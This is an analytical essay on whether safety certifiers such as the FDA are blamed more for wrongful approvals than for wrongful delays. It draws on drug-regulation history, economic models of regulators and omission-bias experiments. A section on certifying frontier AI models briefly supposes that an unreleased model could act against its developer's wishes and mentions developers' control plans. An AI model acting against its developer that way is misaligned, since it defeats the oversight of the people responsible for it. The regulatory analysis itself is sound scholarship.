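# Unequal blame for wrongful approval and wrongful delay in safety certification

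## The argument that certifiers are blamed more for approving than for delaying

Nobody may put an airliner, a nuclear reactor or a new medicine into use until a public body has judged it safe enough. Such a body is a certifier, a person or organisation whose approval a risky product or activity needs, by law or in practice, before it goes ahead. Certifiers can make the mistake of approving something harmful or holding back something good. Critics of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides what medicines Americans can buy, have argued since the 1970s that officials are blamed heavily for harmful approvals and hardly at all for harmful delays. These critics say the agency therefore delays too much, causing deaths that nobody counts.

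Propranolol, a drug that slows the heart and reduces its need for oxygen, drew both complaints. The FDA had already approved it for other conditions when its maker, Ayerst Laboratories, sought approval for angina, chest pain caused by too little blood reaching the heart muscle. In 1970 a committee of outside specialists advised against approval because many trial patients had developed heart failure and the evidence of benefit seemed weak. In April 1973 the committee voted four to one for a qualified mention of angina on the label, and the FDA approved the new use that September.

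Wrongly approving propranolol would have meant that patients with weak hearts went into heart failure on a drug their government had endorsed, while wrongly refusing it earlier would have left people for three years in pain that the drug could have eased. The U.S. Senate's *Examination of the Pharmaceutical Industry, 1973-74* (1974), a printed record of hearings, includes a memorandum in which J. Richard Crout, head of the FDA's Bureau of Drugs, listed thirteen trials he considered adequate. Eleven had appeared by the end of 1969, so much of the evidence for the drug existed before the committee first rejected it. But most of the trials lasted two to four weeks, and only longer experience showed that heart failure was less common than the early results implied. So many doctors were already prescribing propranolol for angina that the committee cited this as a reason to accept it.

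In the summer of 1974, a cardiologist's editorial attacked the FDA for keeping propranolol and similar drugs from patients with high blood pressure. About a week later, the only committee member who had voted no told senators that the FDA had misrepresented the committee's advice. Alexander Schmidt, then the FDA's commissioner, pointed out that "the drugs both sides are talking about are one and the same".

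### How approval works, and what to call the errors

The FDA practises approval regulation, a regime that requires testing and gives a regulator a veto based on the results. A company sends the agency its animal results and a plan for human trials, and the agency has 30 days to review the safety of the trials. The company then tests the drug in people, usually in stages of growing size, and applies to sell it. FDA physicians, pharmacologists and chemists review the data, often with advice from an outside committee, and a senior official signs the decision. Since 1962 companies have had to show not only that a drug is safe but also that it works, with evidence from well-controlled trials. If the evidence falls short, the agency sends a letter listing the deficiencies, and the company can fix them and try again. Crout told the senators that most applications are eventually approved and that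 permanent refusal is uncommon, which means that most refusals are in practice delays.

Writers on the subject often use the statistical terms "type I error" (rejecting a true hypothesis) and "type II error" (failing to reject a false one). These terms cause much confusion because different writers start from opposite hypotheses.

| Starting hypothesis | Type I error | Type II error |
|---|---|---|
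| The drug does not work, or is not safe | Approving a bad drug | Refusing a good drug |
| The drug is safe and effective | Refusing a good drug | Approving a bad drug |

People who design clinical trials use the upper row, while some economists and political scientists who study regulators use the lower one. A reader who moves between the two literatures can get a finding exactly backwards, so plain terms are safer. Wrongful approval means letting through something whose harms outweigh its benefits, and wrongful delay means refusing or postponing something whose benefits outweigh its harms. Blame asymmetry means that the certifier suffers more for one error than for the other, relative to the harm each does. If wrongful approvals did ten times as much damage as wrongful delays, punishing them ten times as hard would involve no asymmetry.

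### Four claims inside one argument

The critics' argument contains four separate claims, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

1. **Victims of wrongful approval are visible and victims of wrongful delay are not.** A patient whom an approved drug injures has a pill bottle, a doctor and perhaps a lawyer. A patient who dies waiting for a drug has a death certificate that names the disease.
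2. **Punishment follows visibility.** Legislators, journalists, courts and superiors act on the harms they can see.
3. **Certifiers respond to punishment.** They lower their approval threshold, the highest probability of serious harm at which they will still approve, or they ask for more data and take longer.
4. **The resulting caution exceeds what serves the public.** A different threshold would leave people better off.

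Each of these can easily fail. For example, some victims of wrongful approval are as hard to see as any victim of delay. Schmidt's own example of a drug disaster was diethylstilbestrol (DES), a hormone that doctors widely gave to pregnant women in the 1940s and 1950s to prevent miscarriage. It did not prevent miscarriage, and in 1971 the physician Arthur Herbst showed that it had raised the rate of vaginal cancer in the women's daughters. The daughters fell ill 15 to 20 years after the treatment, and for most of that time nobody could have identified them as victims of the drug.

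The unequal blame also need not depend on how visible the victims are. Psychologists use the term omission bias for the tendency to judge harm caused by acting more severely than equal harm caused by not acting. If this bias causes the unequal blame, naming and counting the people who died waiting would not make the punishments equal. Publicising the harm caused by delay, the remedy many critics favour, would then do less than they hope.

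The claim that unequal blame changes how reviewers behave also needs its own evidence. A reviewer may be slow because they fear a scandal, the application is poor, the office is short of staff, or they think the drug is dangerous. These causes are hard to tell apart from outside.

The claim about excessive caution is the hardest of the four to establish, because it needs a benchmark for the right amount of caution. Blame may push a certifier towards delay, but other pressures, such as drug companies' large financial stake in approval, may push it back to roughly the right level. The claim also depends on how careful everyone else would be without the certifier. Schmidt, a former head of the FDA, argued in an oral-history interview for the agency (1985) that companies left to themselves would probably test as much or more, because their lawyers would want to guard against product-liability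 suits and FDA approval gives them some protection. This is an opinion rather than a measurement, and he had reasons to think well of the agency. But it does identify a gap in the argument, since some of the delay that critics attribute to the regulator might remain if the regulator were abolished. Estimates of the deaths caused by wrongful approval and by wrongful delay also differ widely.

### Thalidomide and a medal for withholding approval

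The thalidomide disaster is behind the whole debate. In *The Real Thalidomide Baby*, a law student's history of the drug and the agency, Glauberman (1997) recounts how a West German company developed thalidomide as a tranquiliser and fourteen firms came to sell it in forty-six countries. Doctors gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. Thousands of children were born with missing or flipper-like limbs, blindness or deafness; newspaper counts range from 8,000 to 12,000.

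The United States largely escaped because Frances Kelsey, the FDA medical officer in charge of the application, judged it incomplete and would not approve it. She was worried about nerve damage in people taking the drug. Accounts differ on whether she also suspected harm to unborn children. The delay lasted long enough for the birth defects to come to light in Europe. In 1962 President Kennedy gave Kelsey a gold medal for distinguished federal service.

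Under the law at the time, a new drug went on sale automatically after 60 days unless the FDA rejected the application or postponed its effective date, up to a limit of 180 days. Kelsey therefore had to keep acting to hold thalidomide back. Congress changed this in 1962, and the agency must now approve a drug before it can be sold. The change matters if omission bias shapes regulators, because it made approval the act and refusal the omission.

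The same law also required that drugs work. As Glauberman notes, this was an odd lesson to draw from thalidomide, which was an effective sedative but unsafe. The existing law already dealt with safety.

In Glauberman's reading, the success fixed the agency's attitude as "better extremely safe than sorry". Kelsey received a medal for refusing a drug, and it is hard to think of anyone who received one for approving a drug promptly. The medal is limited evidence of unequal blame, though, because her refusal was correct. It doesn't show what happens to an official who wrongly refuses a drug, which is the case the critics care about.

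People could see what harm Kelsey had prevented because thalidomide had already harmed children in Europe. Foreign approvals can expose delay in the same way. In the 1970s, critics compared the medicines on sale in Britain with those on sale in America and began to speak of a drug lag, which is how much later a useful medicine reaches patients in one country than in another, or than it could have. The victims of delay are therefore hardest to see when every country delays at the same time.

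### Friedman, Schmidt and the invisible graveyard

Milton Friedman, the Chicago economist, gave the argument its best-known form in a 1973 *Newsweek* column and again, with Rose Friedman, in *Free to Choose* (1980). He asked readers to imagine themselves as the official deciding whether to approve a drug. If they approved another thalidomide, their names would be on every front page, but if they rejected a drug that would have saved many lives, hardly anyone would know, least of all the patients it might have helped. The company would complain, but people expect companies to complain. Friedman argued that decent people in that position would reject good drugs, so replacing them with other decent people would change nothing. Alex Tabarrok, an economist at George Mason University, later described the patients killed by delay as lying in an "invisible graveyard", a phrase that has stuck.

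Friedman was reasoning from incentives. The critics' main evidence from inside the agency is a remark by Schmidt, which circulates in at least two versions. In the version Glauberman quotes from an essay by Mary Ruwart, Schmidt says that Congress had "rarely, if ever" held a hearing on a failure to approve a drug, compared with "hundreds of hearings" on approvals. Writers on drug regulation usually credit a longer version to a speech at the National Press Club in October 1974. There, Schmidt says he cannot find a single investigation into a failure to approve a drug in the FDA's history, and he spells out the lesson for his staff that approving a controversial drug is likely to bring an inquiry, while refusing it will not.

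Neither wording appears in the statement that Schmidt submitted to the Senate on August 16, 1974, or in his exchange that day with Senator Edward Kennedy about how the agency treated approvals and refusals. The original wording remains unconfirmed. In a sentence from the Senate record that is quoted far less, Schmidt wrote that when faced with hard decisions, "we will knowingly err in the direction of assuring safety". In support, he pointed out that the country had seen no major drug disaster since 1962. He openly admitted that the agency leaned towards caution, and judged it by the disasters it avoided. He presented this lean as what the law intended, and his statement does not establish that fear of Congress caused it.

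The stronger version of the remark also needs qualifying, because Congress had already looked at delay in general. In 1973 a Senate subcommittee heard testimony from Sam Peltzman, an economist who blamed the 1962 law for a fall in the number of new drugs, and the FDA told the same subcommittee that Americans were not missing any breakthroughs. Schmidt may still have been right that no committee had examined the refusal of one particular drug, and that may have remained true until the congressional inquiries of 2026.

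### The reviewers who complained of pressure to approve

The August 1974 hearing is an awkward source for the critics, because its main witnesses said they were blamed for refusing drugs rather than for approving them. Kennedy's committee had called ten current FDA employees and one former employee, most of them physicians who reviewed drug applications. Kennedy told Schmidt the next day that, by their account, superiors never overturned their approvals and questioned their judgment only when they recommended refusal. He said that all eleven had disapproved drugs and that all had been transferred out of their fields.

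Schmidt denied that the agency had a double standard, but he said that denying an application was "worthy of our best care and attention" and that he did not want one person alone to issue a denial. He argued that agreeing with a company raises no controversy, so it naturally gets less discussion. Crout added that an approval letter is easy to write, whereas a refusal has to list every deficiency and may have to survive a legal challenge. Both men meant this as a defence, but it amounts to saying that refusing an application was more work than approving one.

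An outside panel under the law professor Norman Dorsen spent about a year on the charges. Richard Merrill, who became the FDA's general counsel in 1975, said in an interview in the FDA's *History of the U.S. Food and Drug Administration* (2004) that the panel had confirmed them to some extent. Schmidt, in his own FDA interview, called the hearing a planned ambush and said that the panel had essentially verified his findings, which largely cleared the agency. Merrill's less flattering version probably deserves more weight, because he liked Schmidt and sympathised with him. But the panel's first chairman had resigned, complaining of pressure to produce a report that backed the witnesses.

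Schmidt recalled that the cardiovascular division had approved nothing for years, and that some of its staff were transferred to get it working. They included John Nestor, a heart specialist and the best known of the witnesses. Nestor and his colleagues experienced the transfers as punishment for refusing approval, while their managers saw them as a remedy for delay, and they could well have been both.

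These accounts are compatible with Schmidt's remark because officials at different levels answer to different people. A commissioner answers to Congress and the newspapers, and in 1974 both were mostly angry about approvals; the Kennedy hearing was itself an attack on the agency for approving too readily. A reviewer several levels down answers to a division director, who hears from the companies. Blame can therefore push the person who signs the decision towards delay and the person who writes the first draft towards approval, even for the same drug. Anyone testing the four claims has to specify which official they mean.

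The hearings may also have slowed approvals in ways that did not involve fear. The Dorsen panel recommended that reviewers deal with companies at arm's length, with no drop-in visits and a written record of every conversation. Merrill thought that the more formal atmosphere that followed had indirectly contributed to the complaints about drug lag. Schmidt said that he, Crout and the agency's lawyers spent weeks answering the charges, time that could have gone into approving drugs.

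### What a certifier of AI would decide

For artificial intelligence, the comparison depends on what the certifier is certifying. In the United States, a government body called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests frontier AI models, which are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A certifier with the power to refuse approval could face two quite different questions about these models.

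One decision a certifier may face is whether a developer may release an AI model to the public. This is close to the FDA's decision to let a drug go on sale. The model is finished, so testers can check whether its safeguards hold when they try to make it help with a cyberattack or a weapon. Wrongful approval harms users and the people they injure. If the certifier wrongly delays the release, people go without a model that others have already tried, and the developer can show them what they are missing.

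The other is a scaling decision, which determines whether the developer may train a more powerful model or use an existing one to build its successors. The certifier must judge a model that does not exist yet, using tests on weaker models, forecasts of the next model's abilities, and the developer's plans for controlling it. The new model could cause harm before release, because thieves could steal it or it could act against its developer's wishes while still inside the company. The harm from a wrongful delay is also harder to see, because nobody can point to the cures or inventions that an untrained model would have produced. If the critics are right about visibility, the pressure to delay should be stronger for scaling decisions than for releases.

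The closest equivalent in drug regulation is the permission a company needs before it gives a new compound to its first volunteers. Crout insisted to the senators that this was the stage at which the agency should protect the public, well before a company applied to sell the drug. An AI certifier could likewise rule separately on development and sale. It could let a developer train a model but not sell it, or let the developer sell a model but not use it to build the next one.

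## Models of a certifier who wants to avoid blame

The right amount of caution depends on how much each error costs, and a short calculation turns those costs into an approval threshold. Let p be the probability that a product is harmful, H the public's loss from wrongful approval, and D the public's loss from wrongful delay. Approving the product has an expected loss of pH, because the public loses H only if the product turns out to be harmful. Refusing it has an expected loss of (1 − p)D, because the public loses D only if the product was good. Approval is the better choice when pH is smaller than (1 − p)D, which rearranges to:

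p < D / (D + H)

If H is 100 and D is 25, the threshold is 25/125, or 20%. The certifier should approve a product with a 15% chance of being harmful and refuse one with a 25% chance.

### What blame does to the threshold

A certifier who cares about blame may feel only part of either loss. Suppose they feel a share a of H and a share d of D. Each share combines the chance that anybody notices the error with how badly the certifier suffers if somebody does. The certifier now approves when:

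p < dD / (dD + aH)

With H at 100 and D at 25, different shares give these thresholds:

| Share of H felt (a) | Share of D felt (d) | Approval threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 20% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 20% |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | about 3% |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | about 67% |

The weights a and d affect the threshold only through their ratio. A certifier who feels a tenth of both losses has the same threshold as one who feels both in full. Likewise, doubling the punishment for both errors would not change the threshold, though it might make officials work harder or resign. If the threshold is a 20% chance of harm when a equals d, which is odds of 1 to 4, then making a eight times d lowers it to odds of 1 to 32, or about 3%.

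Praising a certifier for one decision has the same effect as blaming them for the opposite one. A medal for refusing a harmful drug, like the one Frances Kelsey received, makes refusing such a drug more attractive relative to approving it, so it works like a higher a (blame for wrongful approval). A medal for approving a good drug promptly would work like a higher d (blame for wrongful delay).

The distorted threshold harms the public only when a product's probability of being harmful falls between that threshold and the right one. If a product has a 10% chance of being harmful, approving it has an expected loss of 10 and refusing it has an expected loss of 22.5. A certifier with a 3% threshold would refuse it, which raises the public's expected loss by 12.5. If nearly every product were either very safe or obviously dangerous, even a large blame asymmetry would do little damage.

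The algebra doesn't require a to be larger than d. Critics of the FDA believe that it is, but the formula applies equally well to a certifier whom blame pushes towards approval, and to stakes as large as human extinction. The formula takes a and d as given, without explaining what determines them. It also assumes that the certifier decides once, on fixed evidence, about a product that would have been submitted whatever the threshold. Economists and political scientists have built models that relax these assumptions, and the direction of the bias varies from model to model.

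### A regulator who hears complaints about one kind of mistake

Clare Leaver's *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior* (2007) explains how unequal blame can arise even when everyone assigning it is fair. The phrase "minimal squawk" comes from George Hilton, who argued in 1972 that regulators pacify companies because they hope to work for them later. Laws have since largely prevented such moves, so Leaver asks whether regulators would behave the same way just to protect their reputation with fellow professionals or employers elsewhere.

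In this model, a regulator supervises an electricity company whose costs are either low or high, with equal probability. Only the company knows which. The regulator can be tough, by opening a review to cut the company's revenue, or generous, by doing nothing. The right decision is to be tough when costs are low and generous when they are high. The regulator has an imperfect clue about the costs, which is right more often if the regulator is able. Regulators know how able they are, but the evaluator (their peers or future employers) knows only that half of all regulators are able. Regulators want both to make the right decision and to have the evaluator think them able.

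The company never prefers toughness. It therefore announces in advance that it will publicise the truth if a tough decision was a mistake, and will say nothing about generous decisions. Suppose that able regulators' clues are right 90% of the time and less able regulators' clues 60% of the time. The model then works as follows:

1. If all regulators follow their clues, both types are generous half the time. A generous decision tells the evaluator nothing, so the evaluator still puts the chance that the regulator is able at 50%.
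2. After a tough decision, the evaluator learns whether it was right. If it was right, the chance rises to 60% (0.9 divided by 0.9 + 0.6). If it was wrong, the chance falls to 20% (0.1 divided by 0.1 + 0.4).
3. An able regulator whose clue calls for toughness can expect the evaluator's estimate to average 56%, which is better than the 50% from being generous. A less able regulator can expect only 44%.
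4. Less able regulators who care enough about their reputation therefore start to ignore clues that call for toughness. With these numbers, they do so once reputation matters more than about 3.3 times as much to them as the satisfaction of being right.
5. They can't ignore such clues every time. If they did, any tough decision would prove that a regulator was able, and even the less able would want to make one. They end up being generous some of the time when their clue calls for toughness.

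As a result, regulators in the model make too many generous decisions, and they are never tough when the clue favors generosity. This bias grows as reputation matters more. It arises even though the evaluator always draws the correct conclusion from the evidence, because the evidence covers only one kind of mistake.

If the company exposes only generous mistakes, the bias reverses and regulators are too tough. If it exposes every mistake, or none, regulators follow their clues and the bias disappears. The direction of the bias therefore depends on which mistakes come to light. Publicizing the hidden mistakes would remove the bias, which it would not do if the cause were omission bias.

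Approving a drug is the equivalent of a generous decision in Leaver's model. A company that the FDA has refused knows its product well and has every reason to complain, which should push reviewers towards approval. This fits what the FDA physicians told senators in 1974. But drugs differ from electricity prices in how evidence comes out. Leaver points out that a rate review reveals the electricity company's costs in court, so outsiders can judge a tough decision much more easily than a decision to do nothing. With drugs, approval produces the evidence, because thousands of patients take the product and some may fall ill. Refusal produces little evidence unless another country approves the drug. With that pattern of exposure, Leaver's model produces the excess toughness that the FDA's critics describe.

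The threat also works only because the company can reveal the truth. An AI developer could publish test results for a finished model that a certifier has blocked, but not for one it was never allowed to train. So the pressure to approve that Leaver describes should be weaker for scaling decisions than for releases.

### The test on American utility commissions

Leaver tested her model on state public utility commissions, the boards that regulate electricity prices in the United States. Commissioners serve fixed terms, and she used term length as a stand-in for how much they care about reputation. A commissioner on a short term will be looking for another job sooner, so outsiders' opinions should matter more to them. If she is right, longer terms should bring more reviews, especially when companies' costs are falling and a price cut is due.

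The rival theory is regulatory capture, in which companies buy favourable decisions. If so, longer terms for commissioners should lead to fewer reviews, because companies and commissioners have more time to build the trust that bribery requires.

Her data cover 99 privately owned electricity companies in 39 states from 1982 to 1990. Five of the states changed their commissioners' terms, and the average term in those states fell from 6.6 to 4.8 years. Pennsylvania made the biggest change, from ten years to five in 1986. In the five states, the share of companies facing a new review fell from 63.6% in 1982 to 4.6% in 1990. In the 24 states that kept long terms throughout, it fell from 57.1% to 24.5%. The drop was therefore 26.4 percentage points larger in the states that changed terms. The standard error is 14.6 points, so this result is significant only at the 10% level, and it rests on five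 states.

Regressions that control for companies' finances, other features of the commissions and state politics give similar results. Moving from a five-year to a six-year term is associated with a rise of about 6 percentage points in the yearly chance of a review. The rise is about 12 points for companies whose costs had fallen the most and zero for those whose costs had risen the most. Leaver expected this pattern, and capture would produce the opposite, although the difference between falling and rising costs is not statistically significant in some of her specifications.

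One objection is that longer terms may merely have encouraged companies to ask for reviews. The yearbooks Leaver used do not consistently record whether the company or the commission asked. But companies usually ask for a review when they want to charge more, so under this explanation electricity prices should have been higher where terms were long. They were lower, by about 0.07 cents per kilowatt-hour for each extra year of term. Another objection is that long-serving commissioners may be better at running reviews. Leaver replies that reviews dropped soon after states shortened commissioners' terms, before the commissioners had lost any experience. This is a decent answer, but she did not follow individual commissioners, which would have settled the matter.

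Leaver's estimate that an extra year of term saves each household about $20 a year looks too high. It assumes that a household used 105 million BTU of electricity a year, or nearly 31,000 kilowatt-hours. American households at the time used roughly 9,000 kilowatt-hours a year, and the larger figure looks like their use of all fuels combined. With the lower figure, the saving would be about $6. This correction doesn't change the direction of the effect, and the version she published in the *American Economic Review* in 2009 also links longer terms to more reviews and lower bills.

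The test supports the idea that officials' concern for their future affects their decisions. It is weaker evidence about blame itself, because Leaver observed neither the companies' complaints nor the commissioners' ability. If she is right, some popular reforms would backfire. After a scandal at the Bank of Italy in 2005, for example, Italy's economy minister proposed limiting the governor to a five-year term. Leaver warns that a shorter term could make the governor more anxious to keep banks quiet. She would rather fund forums where consumers can expose decisions that favour companies, and would have independent auditors publicise good decisions as well as bad ones.

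### Officials who give in and superiors who compensate

Complaints can be one-sided even when people aren't complaining strategically. A guilty suspect whom the police let go does not report the mistake, and neither does a patient whose insurer pays for an unnecessary operation. Canice Prendergast's *The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency* (2003) models how this affects officials who decide whether to give clients a benefit, when clients want it whether or not they deserve it.

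In his model, a superior can discover the truth about a case by paying for an investigation, and penalises the official for any mistake it reveals. Clients complain only when the official has wrongly denied them a benefit, so every complaint points to a real error. It therefore makes sense for the superior to investigate complaints heavily and check only a sample of the cases in which the official granted the benefit.

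Suppose the official is right 80% of the time, the cost of investigating rises with the square of its probability, and the evidence in a particular case points to refusal. If the official refuses, there is a 20% chance that the decision is wrong, in which case the client complains, the superior investigates, and the official is penalized. If the official grants the benefit, there is an 80% chance that the decision is wrong, but nobody complains. The superior checks only 20% of grants, since 80% of honest grants are correct, so the risk of a penalty is 80% of 20%, or 16%. Giving in is therefore safer than refusing honestly, and with costs of this form, this holds for any official who is less than perfectly accurate.

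A superior who understands this will ignore some valid complaints and check more grants than seems worthwhile. With the numbers above, the best policy is to investigate about 95% of complaints instead of all of them, and about 24% of grants instead of 20%. The official then faces a 19% risk whether he grants or refuses, so he has no reason to give in. The adjustment has to be larger for less accurate officials because they have more to fear from refusing. Oddly, this means the superior should ignore more of the valid complaints against poor officials than against good ones.

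These countermeasures push the agency toward refusal instead. The superior lets some wrongful refusals stand and reverses more wrongful grants, so clients get the benefit less often than they would if investigations served only to find mistakes. Prendergast also argues that agencies should let officials take longer to decide than the value of the extra information alone would justify, because officials who are surer of the facts are less afraid to refuse.

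This makes it hard to infer officials' fears from their agency's behavior. The FDA's critics see a slow agency that often refuses approval, and conclude that its staff are afraid of approving. In Prendergast's model, an agency can be slow and inclined to refuse because its staff are afraid of refusing and their superiors have compensated for that fear.

The FDA of 1974 does not seem to have compensated in this way. If the witnesses at the Kennedy hearing were right, superiors questioned only refusals, and Prendergast would expect officials to give in under that arrangement. But his model leaves out the injured third party. When a drug harms patients quickly, the resulting complaints make approval riskier for the official. DES is closer to the case he describes because its harm took many years to appear.

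Prendergast's examples are suggestive rather than systematic, such as press reports that American tax auditors became timid after Congress tightened its oversight of them. In *Consumers and Agency Problems*, Prendergast (2002) finds that client feedback improves decisions when clients and superiors want the same thing. When they disagree, feedback can make decisions worse, and an agency may do better by making it harder to complain. Another remedy is to choose officials who already lean one way. In *The Motivation and Bias of Bureaucrats*, Prendergast (2007) argues that some agencies work best with staff who favour their clients and others with staff who are hostile to them, but that the people who volunteer for a job will not necessarily have the bias it needs.

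### A certifier who can wait for evidence

The threshold formula treats refusal as final, but most refusals of drugs are really requests for more evidence. In the example with H at 100 and D at 25, approving a product with a 15% chance of being harmful is better than refusing it forever. But if one more trial would settle whether the product is harmful, and the delay would mean a loss of 4 to the public if it is good, then approving now has an expected loss of 15, while waiting has an expected loss of 85% of 4, or 3.4. A certifier who waits is doing what the public would want, even though the risk is below the 20% threshold, so blame isn't needed to explain the caution.

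Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, built a model of the FDA around this value of waiting in *Protection without Capture* (2004). The agency does not know how dangerous a drug is. Trials produce a continuous stream of noisy evidence, which the agency uses to keep revising its estimate of the danger. It approves the drug when the estimate falls below a limit. The limit is strict at first, when there is much left to learn, and loosens towards the point where the danger equals the benefit the agency gets from approving. No drug is approved immediately, and some are never approved, even though the agency in the model has no formal power to reject them. The agency delays drugs that meet the final standard but eventually approves them all.

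Carpenter's model brings in blame by assuming that the agency cannot repair its reputation by withdrawing a bad drug, because observers will conclude that it should never have approved the drug. But a withdrawal does help the public. Suppose that regulators could spot the harm early and withdraw the product in the example after it had done 10 units of damage instead of 100. Approving it now and watching carefully would have an expected loss of 1.5, compared with 3.4 from waiting. A certifier whose blame would not be reduced by the early withdrawal still faces an expected loss of 15 from approving, and so waits. The avoidable delay should therefore be greatest for products whose harms are easy to reverse but embarrassing to the certifier.

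Carpenter's aim was to explain why large companies get faster approvals, so he does not make this comparison with the public interest. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2021) studies the best mix of testing before approval and learning afterwards when approval can be reversed. Another extension, *Dynamic Stochastic Learning in Regulatory Optimization* (Carpenter and Grimmer, 2007), adds rare, stark events to the steady flow of evidence and shows that these events can make a regulator err more often.

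Delay also harms the agency politically in Carpenter's model, more for some drugs than for others. The agency gains more from approving a drug, and so approves it faster, when the disease is common, patients have no other treatment, and they and their allies are well organised. AIDS activists crowded the FDA's headquarters while the agency was reviewing the drug ddI, and it approved the drug quickly. In the threshold formula, d was high for AIDS drugs and low for drugs whose future users were not organised.

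Carpenter also assumes that patients stop pressing the agency once they have a drug that works for them, even if a better one is waiting. Suppose every drug for a disease helps 60% of the patients who take it. The first drug helps 60% of all patients. The second helps 60% of the remaining 40%, or 24% of the total, and the third helps less than 10%. The agency therefore has much less reason to hurry over the second drug than over the first, and the biggest drop in urgency comes between those two. If this is right, delays to improvements on existing treatments attract the least blame. A much better second drug can still overcome this disadvantage.

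Companies that apply often also get faster decisions, because the agency is less uncertain about their products. Up to a point, this holds even for a company with a poor safety record. The agency may approve that company's drug sooner than an equally promising one from a company it has never dealt with. Carpenter's main point is that favouritism and ordinary learning can look the same to someone who sees only the approval dates.

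### Companies that adapt to the certifier

A threshold also affects which products companies bring to the certifier. In *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (2007), Carpenter and Michael Ting, a political scientist at Columbia, model this effect with a company that knows more about its product than the regulator does. The company can run up to two trials with public results, and can then apply for approval or give up. Trials and applications cost money. The regulator wants a higher standard than the company does.

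Suppose products have a quality between 0 and 100 and the regulator wants at least 39. The company knows whether its product is strong, with an expected quality of 37.5, or weak, with an expected quality of 25. A successful first trial raises these estimates to about 44 and 33. The regulator would like to approve the strong product and refuse the weak one, but both have the same record of one success. Approving everything with that record would lead companies with weak products to apply too, while refusing everything would turn away the strong products. Unless strong products are common enough for the regulator to approve them all, it approves some applications and refuses others that look identical. Some companies with weak products apply after one success, and others run a second trial or drop out.

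Both errors therefore happen without any blame asymmetry. They come from the company's private knowledge, and a regulator who had that knowledge and could run its own trials would make neither. The balance between the errors depends on the regulator's standard, and a higher standard means fewer wrongful approvals but more wrongful refusals. Carpenter and Ting take the standard as given, but suggest that a public or legislature afraid of a disaster would demand a higher one.

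A regulator's strictness also changes what companies submit. In much of the model, the average quality of submitted products exactly equals the regulator's standard, so a stricter regulator receives better products. A high approval rate is therefore weak evidence of leniency. The high approval rate that Crout described to senators could come from a lax agency or from one so strict that companies don't bother to submit weak products. Carpenter and Ting had reliable records for 16,723 drugs that had reached human trials over about 30 years, and companies had submitted only 2,789 of them, or about one in six, to the FDA. Companies had abandoned the rest or left them in limbo, for reasons that surely include failed drugs as well as expectations about the agency.

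Some delay also happens before the FDA sees an application. If the agency is pessimistic about a type of product, a company with a strong product of that type may run a second trial even though the first met the standard. Patients wait longer, but the extra time does not count as part of the agency's review.

Carpenter and Ting tested only what their model implies about wrongful approvals. Their two main signs of a mistaken approval were serious warnings that the FDA later added to a drug's label and withdrawal of the drug in another rich country. Among large companies' drugs with long development times, more experienced companies had fewer apparent mistakes on both measures, as the model predicts. For drugs with short development times, the model predicts that more experienced companies will have more mistakes, but the evidence for this is thin because the effect was significant only in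 a group of 18 drugs.

They also found some evidence that wrongful approvals became rarer after 1992, when companies began to pay the FDA fees that funded faster reviews. They argue that faster review makes applying less burdensome, so an application is weaker evidence of the company's confidence and the regulator rejects more applications. The result was significant on only one of two measures, and they acknowledge that better hazard detection methods could explain it instead.

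The test excludes wrongful refusals because they could not be counted. Most drugs that other countries approve eventually reach the American market, so very few count as rejected in the United States and successful elsewhere. Identifying a drug that every country had wrongly refused would have required information that the regulators themselves did not have.

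## Experiments and surveys on blame and pressure

Models can be used to predict how unequal blame would affect a certifier, but not to measure how unequally people assign blame. Psychologists have measured this with pairs of stories in which someone brings about the same harm, once by acting and once by failing to act. Readers know everything that happened in both stories, so the experiments separate omission bias from the effect of some people's suffering being more visible than others'.

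### Harm from acting and harm from standing by

In the best-known story, a club tennis player called John is about to face the champion Ivan Lendl in a final. John knows that Lendl is allergic to cayenne pepper and that the club's salad dressing contains it. In some endings John recommends the dressing, and in others Lendl orders it himself while John keeps quiet. Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991), in *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, asked 57 students to rate John's immorality on a scale from 0 to −100, and 65% rated his silence less bad than recommending the dressing. In a story about a witness who either lies to the police about a car accident or lets them fine the wrong driver, 68% judged silence less bad. When the students imagined sitting on a jury, 34 would have made John pay Lendl more for recommending the dressing than for keeping quiet, and none would have done the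 reverse.

Recommending the dressing might seem to show a stronger wish to do harm. To remove that difference, the researchers told 36 people that John was about to recommend it when Lendl ordered it. They changed the witness story in the same way. Of the 35 people who saw equal intentions in at least one story, 12 still judged the act worse, and nobody judged the omission worse. The bias was less common than before, though the researchers had also changed how people gave their answers.

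Of the 26 students who showed the bias in the tennis story and gave clear answers about causation, 22 explained their ratings by saying that John had done less to cause the illness when he kept quiet. Omission bias and visibility may therefore be harder to separate in real life than in the laboratory. When a disease kills a waiting patient, it hides the delay, and anyone who does learn of the delay can still attribute the death to the disease.

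Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020), in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, repeated the experiment with 313 Americans. Each person saw only one ending per story, so they could not compare the act with the omission directly. People who read about the act still rated it more immoral than others rated the omission, by a little under half a standard deviation.

*Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (Yeung, Yay and Feldman, 2022) combined 21 samples from 13 articles and found an average bias against acts, compared with omissions, of 0.45 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.77). If ratings follow a bell curve, an effect of that size means that a random person judging the act would be harsher than a random person judging the omission about 62% of the time. There were some signs of publication bias, but the effect remained after most corrections for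 it. The effect was stronger for blame and moral judgments than for people's own decisions, so onlookers may blame acts more even when the deciding official has no such bias.

Officials may also get less leniency for omissions than John did. *Social Roles and the Moral Judgment of Acts and Omissions* (Haidt and Baron, 1996) reports three experiments that varied the relationship between the person causing harm and the victim. The gap between judgments of acts and omissions was larger when that person's role carried little responsibility for the victim. Protecting patients is a drug regulator's job, so people who know about a harmful delay might judge it more harshly than a bystander's silence.

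### How many vaccine deaths people accept

In Ritov and Baron's *Reluctance to Vaccinate* (1990), participants imagined a flu epidemic that would kill 10 in every 10,000 unvaccinated children. A vaccine would prevent the flu but would itself kill some children. Participants named the highest vaccine death rate at which they would still vaccinate their own child. Someone who cared only about the child's survival would accept any rate below 10 in 10,000.

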